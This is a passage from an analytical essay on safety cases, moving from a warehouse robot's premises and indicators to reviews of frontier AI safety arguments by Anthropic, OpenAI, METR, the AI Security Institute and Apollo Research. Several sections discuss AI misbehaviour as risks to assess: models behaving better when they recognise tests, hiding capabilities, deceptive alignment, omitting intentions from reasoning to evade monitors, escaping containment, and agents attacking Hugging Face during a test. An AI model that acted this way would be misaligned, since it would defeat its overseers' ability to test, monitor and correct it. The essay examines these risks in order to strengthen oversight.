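Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these techniques try to assess an argument's soundness and strength at the same time. In Assurance 2.0, people first check that every claim deserves to count as true. A claim with almost no support would fail this check, and the developers would have to fix the argument before anyone calculated anything. Their formula also multiplies by the confidence that the hazard list is complete. If confidence in the rest of the argument is 90%, the result is 76.5% for the original list and 0.009% for the hopeless one. They consider the splitting example contrived, because a tenth of a test campaign deserves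 less confidence than the whole campaign.

This is a good answer to the extreme examples, but it is still easy to choose the wrong formula. The average confidence in the robot's five premises is 0.986, which is higher than the greatest possible chance that all five are true. In their testing example, Bloomfield and Rushby average 99%, 97% and 92% to get 96% for an argument that needs all three claims, although the chance that all three are true can't exceed 92%. They point out that the average ignores how the claims depend on each other, and they correct for this with the more detailed model described earlier.

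There is also little evidence that any of these numbers improve decisions. Only two of the twelve techniques came with an empirical evaluation, one an experiment with 31 master's students and the other a survey of 21 safety experts. Graydon and Holloway want further validation before anyone relies on such techniques to approve a critical system. Bloomfield and Rushby replied with arguments but no experiments.

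Words can mislead people too. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that people understood "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion, and that this contributed to its failure. Before the Challenger disaster, by contrast, NASA's managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were too low, while engineers had serious concerns about the rocket's seals in cold weather.

The robot's figures are probably most useful for deciding what to work on next. Halving the doubt about the detector raises the lower bound from 0.93 to 0.945, while removing all doubt about the delay raises it only to 0.935.

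### Turning premises into indicators

A confidence of 0.93 also needs careful interpretation once the robot is at work. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for the overall risk R, where P is the confidence that the argument is correct:

R = P × (risk if it is correct) + (1 − P) × (risk if it isn't)

Suppose the robot approaches people 200 times a day. It never hits anyone if the premises are true, and hits one person in 10,000 approaches if they aren't. The second case means 0.02 collisions a day, so R is 0.07 × 0.02 = 0.0014 a day, or an average of about one collision every two years. But the actual rate in a warehouse would be either zero or about one every 50 days, and the developers need to find out which, preferably before anyone is injured.

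UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to keep checking their safety case with safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines an indicator as a measured value and a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the value crosses the threshold, the claim is false. A measurement such as "Camera 1 misses 1% of objects" becomes an indicator only after someone has determined how many misses the rest of the system can tolerate.

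Some indicators only make sense for a whole fleet. If a safety case allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million km, a single incident doesn't disprove the claim. Someone has to check the whole fleet's record to see whether the rate is higher than that.

Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, distinguish lagging indicators, which count events such as collisions, from leading indicators, which warn of trouble before serious harm occurs. UL 4600 doesn't allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone.

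For the robot, the indicators might be:

| Premise | Measurement | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Distance at which the network first detects each person | Below 2.5 m | Cap the speed at 1.2 m/s while the vision team reviews the video |
| Braking | Deceleration during each stop, from an accelerometer | Below 1.7 m/s² | Cap the speed at 1.2 m/s until the maintenance manager finds the cause |
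| People | Video of people who walk towards the moving robot or step in less than 2.0 m ahead | One person | Close the aisle to pedestrians |
| Delay | Time between detection and braking | Above 0.35 s | Stop using the robot and check the latest software update |
| Wheel-speed sensor | Sensor reading compared with the speed timed between two floor markers | Reading below the timed speed | Stop using the robot until someone recalibrates the sensor |

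The thresholds for the detector, the brakes and the delay can give some warning before a premise fails. A deceleration of 1.6 m/s² doesn't contradict the premise about braking, but it shows that the brakes have little in reserve. Strictly speaking, the developers should add the claim "the brakes achieve at least 1.7 m/s²" to the safety case for the indicator to test. The other two indicators can show only that a premise has already failed, although the robot's margin may still prevent a collision.

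The measurements also depend on premises. If the developers measured braking with the wheel-speed sensor, a skid would look like excellent braking, because locked wheels stop turning while the robot keeps sliding. The table therefore specifies an accelerometer.

The action should match the risk. Ratiu and colleagues mention lowering a vehicle's speed, keeping it out of certain areas and, in an extreme case, grounding the whole fleet. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) also use measurements to revise the risk assessment itself, with self-taxiing aircraft as their example. If the robot's braking indicator gave a warning every week, the developers should raise their doubt about the brakes above 0.02.

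A claim can also be false when its indicator hasn't crossed its threshold. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose indicators for the indicators, which they call meta-SPIs. One of them detects harm that occurs even though no lower-level indicator has crossed its threshold. The robot's developers could investigate every contact with a person to find out which measurement would have revealed the danger beforehand.

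### A failure that nobody would see in time

The detector's indicator has a serious gap because the log records a distance only for people the network detects. The recorded distances could look perfect until the robot hits someone it never detected. At 1.5 m/s, the robot covers 2.0 m in about 1.3 seconds, so nobody could step in after noticing the mistake.

Ratiu and colleagues acknowledge that a warning may come too late to prevent harm. When that is likely, the developers can't justify deployment by promising to monitor the premise. They need either strong enough evidence before deployment or a different design.

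To collect more evidence safely, a person could drive the robot while the network only records what it detects, and reviewers could check the video for anyone the network missed. Reviewers would need about 30,000 approaches, or 150 days at 200 a day, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss by a network that misses one person in 10,000. For a network that misses one in a million, they would need about 41 years at the same rate.

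Starting on a small scale doesn't solve this problem either. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how confidence in a new type of aircraft can grow in stages. At first the confidence needs to cover only a few aircraft for a few months, and experience without failures then justifies wider use. If engineers are already 95% confident that there are no critical faults, then after a period without failures, a period ten times as long is likely to go well too. But the engineers need good reasons for that initial confidence. With the robot, a small trial would put fewer people at risk, but the first sign that it had missed someone could still be an injury.

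The laser scanner is a better solution if the developers can show that it won't fail for the same reasons as the network. It can stop the robot for an obstacle that the network has missed, and the log can record each disagreement between the two, which gives the developers early warning that the network may be missing people. Until the scanner is working, the robot should operate only in aisles closed to people.

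## Judging how published frontier AI safety cases treat their premises

The warehouse robot's safety case combines a few proofs with about half a dozen unproved premises, but in safety arguments for frontier AI, almost every premise is unproved. When Anthropic published sketches of such arguments, it thought that nobody could mathematically guarantee an AI system's safety in the real world, but it still wanted a clear argument that readers could check, ideally one that put a limit on the probability of catastrophe. A reviewer should therefore look for the few premises that matter most, since sorting the proved from the unproved would reveal little.

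### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer can ask these questions about any safety case:

1. What does the top claim cover? It should name the system, the version, the use and the date.
2. What has to be true for each step to work, including anything the developer hasn't written down?
3. Has the developer marked each of these premises, in words precise enough to turn out false?
4. What evidence supports the premise, and did the tests match the conditions of use?
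5. Which conclusions lose their support if the premise is false, and can a reader work this out from the document?
6. Can the premises all be true together, and do they agree with the evidence?
7. What observation would show that the premise is false, and would anyone make it before serious harm?
8. Who outside the company has checked the argument, what did they see that the public can't, and who could stop them publishing?

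If the case contains a formal proof, the reviewer also has to read the theorem's hypotheses and definitions and audit its axioms.

The answers are about the document. A developer may have good reasons it hasn't published, so a reviewer should write "the report gives no argument for this premise" rather than "the developer has no reason to believe it".

Two premises come up in most safety arguments about frontier AI. The first is that the tests bring out everything the model can do, but a model may fail a test only because the testers gave it poor instructions or too few tools. The second is that the model behaves in use as it did under test, which would be false if it recognised tests and behaved better in them.

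### The AI Security Institute's cyber template

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, wrote a template for arguing that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. This is called an inability argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, give its top claim as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two smaller claims support it:

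- The system wouldn't make attackers who use conventional cyberattacks more effective in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
- The system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

The words "even without safeguards" are a good choice. They make the claim harder to establish, but the argument no longer depends on the premise that the safeguards work.

The two smaller claims don't establish the top claim on their own. The claim about conventional attacks concerns people who use the model to attack someone. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test, with no outside attacker directing them. If a deployed model did the same thing with conventional methods, both smaller claims could be true and the top claim false. The argument needs a side-claim, such as "every cyber risk from this system comes either from an attacker who uses it or from a novel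 attack", which few reviewers would accept today.

The claim about novel attacks has a different problem. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the template supports it directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the two. A developer would have to state the premises in that argument. If the evidence is that the model failed some tests, the claim also needs the premise that the tests cover every kind of novel attack, and nobody can list attacks that haven't been invented yet.

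| Premise | Is it marked? | Does the template show what depends on it? | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests bring out everything the model can do | Not for novel attacks | Not for novel attacks | Someone with better tools gets the same model to pass a test it had failed |
| The tests cover every realistic setting | Only through the words "any realistic setting" | Partly | A real attacker benefits from the model in a setting nobody tested |
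| Every cyber risk falls under one of the two smaller claims | Not in either claim | No | A model attacks someone by conventional means without an attacker's help |

A developer who fills in the template can add the missing premises. However, the Hugging Face attack suggests that developers will soon be unable to use inability arguments about cyberattacks for their strongest models. Barrett and colleagues thought an inability argument might be enough for the models of the time, but expected that more capable models would need arguments that the developer can control or trust them.

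### Confidence in a small part of the template

Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0 to find out how much confidence a reader could have in such an argument. Their procedure was roughly as follows:

1. Check that the argument is logically sound and complete.
2. Estimate the probability that each claim at the bottom of the argument is true.
3. Have challengers, some from outside the company, look for defeaters.
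4. Combine the probabilities into a single figure for the top claim.

Barrett and colleagues produced the estimates by adapting the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts give their estimates and reasons, read each other's answers and then revise their own. They replaced the experts with language models, so other people can repeat the exercise and read the reasoning behind each number. But a repeatable estimate isn't necessarily accurate. Language models learn from much of the same text, so a panel of them may agree because they share a blind spot.

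The calculation covered a fragment of the template with only seven components, all of which the argument needs. To have 95% confidence in the fragment's conclusion, a developer needs about 99.3% confidence in each component. Both ways of combining the doubts give this answer:

- adding the doubts: 1 − 0.05 / 7 ≈ 0.993
- multiplying independent probabilities: 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993

If the developer had 95% confidence in each component instead, it would have only about 65% to 70% confidence in the conclusion. A case with 70 components would need about 99.93% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can reach such levels for claims about what attackers will do.

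They caution that other structures may work better, for example when several different arguments support the same claim. The developer can also make a weaker claim. "The probability of cyber harm above a stated cost is at most 1%" is easier to support than "there is no cyber risk", though somebody then has to decide whether 1% is acceptable. Standards for cars and aircraft software set how much assurance each level of risk requires, but Barrett and colleagues found no such standard for frontier AI.

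They concluded that the numbers are hard to get but that trying to get them can improve a safety case. Their method for choosing which defeater to investigate first is probably more useful than the final percentage. They weigh how much the defeater would lower confidence in the top claim, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to be right, and how much work it would take to resolve.

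### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, of the University of York, think the problems with safety cases for frontier AI start before anyone writes the argument. In their view, most of these cases try to show that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. They contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because engineers made decisions throughout development to reduce the chance of harm, and testing was only one step.

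Even an inability argument, which claims that a model can't help an attacker, needs the model's training history, because it assumes that the tests bring out everything the model can do. If training accidentally rewarded the model for doing badly on certain tasks, its failures on those tasks would be poor evidence of inability. The developer's training records might reveal this when the test results don't.

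Feakins and colleagues also identify an unproved premise behind the whole field, that safety case methods from nuclear power and aviation carry over to AI. People assume this when they justify AI safety cases partly by the long use of safety cases in those industries. If AI developers borrow the name and leave out the methods, that record doesn't support their safety cases. The premise is weaker still because, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledged, there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work even in those industries.

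Their alternative starts with a risk assessment. The developer identifies hazardous events, estimates their risk, decides how to control and monitor them, and sets an acceptable level of risk. The safety argument follows from this work and stays in use until the developer retires the system. Their worked example covers two hazardous events. The first is a model having capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing different ones. Both belong in a single argument because they can interact. A deceptive model might hide its knowledge of biology during tests, which would undermine the evidence about weapons.

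Habli and others at York published the BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument in 2025. This framework likewise requires a safety case to cover the people and organisations around a model as well as the model itself. That would help with premises such as "staff will act on an alarm", which no test of the model can support.

### Anthropic's February 2026 risk report

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that particular risks from its models are low. In one section of its February 2026 report, it argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, examined this argument claim by claim in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

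According to METR, Anthropic's argument has three main steps. First, Opus 4.6 can't easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, so it can't fully automate AI research. Second, AI research is an "early proxy" for research in other dangerous fields, so the model can't automate those either. Third, Anthropic believes this is enough to consider the risk low for now.

The evidence for the first step came mainly from a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because the model did too well on most of the company's autonomy tests for them to be informative. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was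 1%, so the survey couldn't show that the chance was very low.

Five of the 16 initially gave other answers. Anthropic contacted the five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had changed their minds. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it received only summaries of these conversations. Following up only on the worrying answers can bias a survey even when everyone is honest. If two people misread the question, one answering too high and the other too low, the follow-up corrects only the answer that was too high.

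Anthropic wrote that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined," but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) criticised the claim in its original review, then dropped the point from an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

| Premise | Is it marked? | Is the conclusion shown to depend on it? | What would show it false |
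|---|---|---|---|
| Staff can judge what the model could do within three months | Partly: Anthropic expects such judgements to become more ambiguous | Yes, the survey is the main evidence | The model replaces a researcher after staff called this unlikely |
| AI can automate AI research before research in other dangerous fields | Yes, as an "early proxy", but without an argument | Yes | A model automates most work in biology while it still can't replace an entry-level AI researcher |
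| Ruling out full automation is enough | Yes, as something Anthropic believes | Yes | AI progress speeds up dramatically while people still direct the research |

METR thought the premise about the proxy was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it, such as a comparison of how models perform against experts in each field. It was uncertain about the premise that ruling out full automation is enough. AI might run all the experiments, write the code and analyse the results while people only choose the direction. If choosing the direction took a tenth of the researchers' time and AI did the rest almost instantly, the same people could complete ten times as many projects. Limited computing power would reduce the speed-up, but it could still be dangerous.

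Anthropic labels its unverified premises fairly well here, but its evidence for them is weaker. It stated two doubtful premises openly, in sentences that begin "We believe", so METR was able to challenge them directly.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on the absence, in the months since Opus 4.6's release, of credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field. With only the evidence in the report, METR would probably have disagreed. The conclusion seems to be true, but much of the support for it came after the release and so couldn't have justified it at the time. The three months in the survey question had also passed or nearly passed when METR published its findings on 8 May.

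METR recommended making future surveys more informative by offering an answer option such as "less than 1%", including more participants and using neutral wording. The survey's title had mentioned the safety level that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and one table's questions were about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also suggested tracking measurements that might give an earlier warning, such as how efficiently the company's algorithms use computing power.

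Anthropic had more evidence than it published. It gave METR details of how staff used the model, examples of the model's mistakes and some results from monitoring for faster progress. This evidence lowered METR's estimate of the risk but did not settle the matter. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR wants future agreements to allow the company to redact text but not to veto publication.

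METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined an argument about models that take harmful actions on their own, a risk that Anthropic called very low but not negligible. METR also reviewed unredacted copies of two versions of a similar report for Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence in the later version generally clear, although more analysis would have helped in places.

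Anthropic's August 2026 report covers events only up to 15 July, so readers have to assume that nothing important changed between then and the day they read it. Outside review isn't automatic. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review, but the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust hadn't done so.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could hardly argue that its strongest agents were unable to attack anyone. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, is about keeping capable models safe during training. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational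 north star".

These are guidelines and contain no finished argument, so a reviewer can't trace a conclusion back to its premises. The reviewer can still ask whether a developer who followed the guidelines would state its premises explicitly.

Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how people would challenge each safety case. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. The dissent report is close to the countercase that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can stop the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is valid.

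If a new problem might invalidate a safety case, the developer has to begin a plan to pause all affected runs. The developer can do this quickly only if someone already knows which runs depend on which premises, so the rule would work best with something like a dependency table.

| Premise | What the guidelines ask for | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't behave better because it recognises a test | Measure how often it recognises tests, and set limits that block the run | It misbehaves more when it has no sign that it is in a test |
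| Monitoring catches misbehaviour | Monitoring that misses few cases of known types, and an automatic pause if nobody answers a priority alert | An investigator finds an incident in the records that set off no alert |
| The model can't get out of its test environment | Repeated attempts to break the containment | The model reaches something outside |
| The developers have listed all the remaining risks | A check that the list of residual risks is complete | An incident that matches nothing on the list |

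The last premise is the most doubtful. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi worries about relying on a list of risks at all, and doesn't think the full set of guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wants developers to treat a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This is sensible, because a blocked attempt can show that a premise about the model is false before anyone is harmed.

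A safety case for a training run doesn't justify releasing the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports OpenAI's caveat that the guidelines cover neither internal nor external deployment. To release the model, a developer would need a further argument that it behaves safely with real users and wider access.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases. It also writes that during research it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", meaning it can't fully count on models to do what their developers intend, so it relies heavily on containment and monitoring. This makes clear which premise the argument avoids. But OpenAI adds that alignment becomes more important as models gain wider access during deployment, when more people could be harmed. Its case for deployment therefore has to explain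 what new evidence supports a premise it couldn't fully rely on in research.

OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that others can help if one fails, but this works only if the layers don't fail for the same reason. OpenAI says its monitoring depends on how reliably a model's reasoning and actions reveal unsafe behaviour. A model that left its intentions out of its reasoning might evade the monitors and also look better aligned in tests. A safety case that counts monitoring and alignment tests as separate protections should label their independence as a premise.

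### What developers have to disclose

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes close to requiring part of a premise register. Developers who sign it agree to report to the EU's AI Office why they consider a model's most serious risks acceptable, and under what reasonably foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. Those conditions are similar to the register's field for what would show a premise false. But the Code doesn't require developers to list every assumption, and the public may see only a summary of what they report.

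Developers' own frameworks mostly set out which risks they assess and what they publish. In May 2026, OpenAI announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with the EU Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (OpenAI, 2026). The framework applies to the models OpenAI releases, but it applies to models used inside the company only where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight.

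OpenAI also has an older Preparedness Framework. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported in April 2025 that the company planned to publish two reports with each new model, one on its capabilities and another on its safeguards. Readers would still need an argument that the safeguards are enough for the capabilities. The framework also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided the overall level of risk didn't increase. That condition is an unproved premise about the whole industry, and OpenAI would need to publish its evidence that the condition held before outsiders could judge a decision to adjust the requirements.

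Agreements with outside assessors may reveal more than the rules do. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with four organisations, including METR. One of the others, Apollo Research, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will examine four claims:

- Training didn't give models an incentive to do this.
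- Demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Each claim is precise enough for evidence to count against it, and a single recorded attempt would refute the third. But the evidence for the third claim depends on the fourth. If OpenAI's monitors notice only one attempt in ten, ten attempts would all go unnoticed about 35% of the time. Apollo's report on internal use should therefore show how reliably the monitors detect attempts before citing the absence of recorded attempts as evidence for the third claim.

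Apollo will publish its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. It can publish something it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its findings. Readers should then treat the premise in question as unsupported by the public evidence, although OpenAI's staff may know whether it is true.
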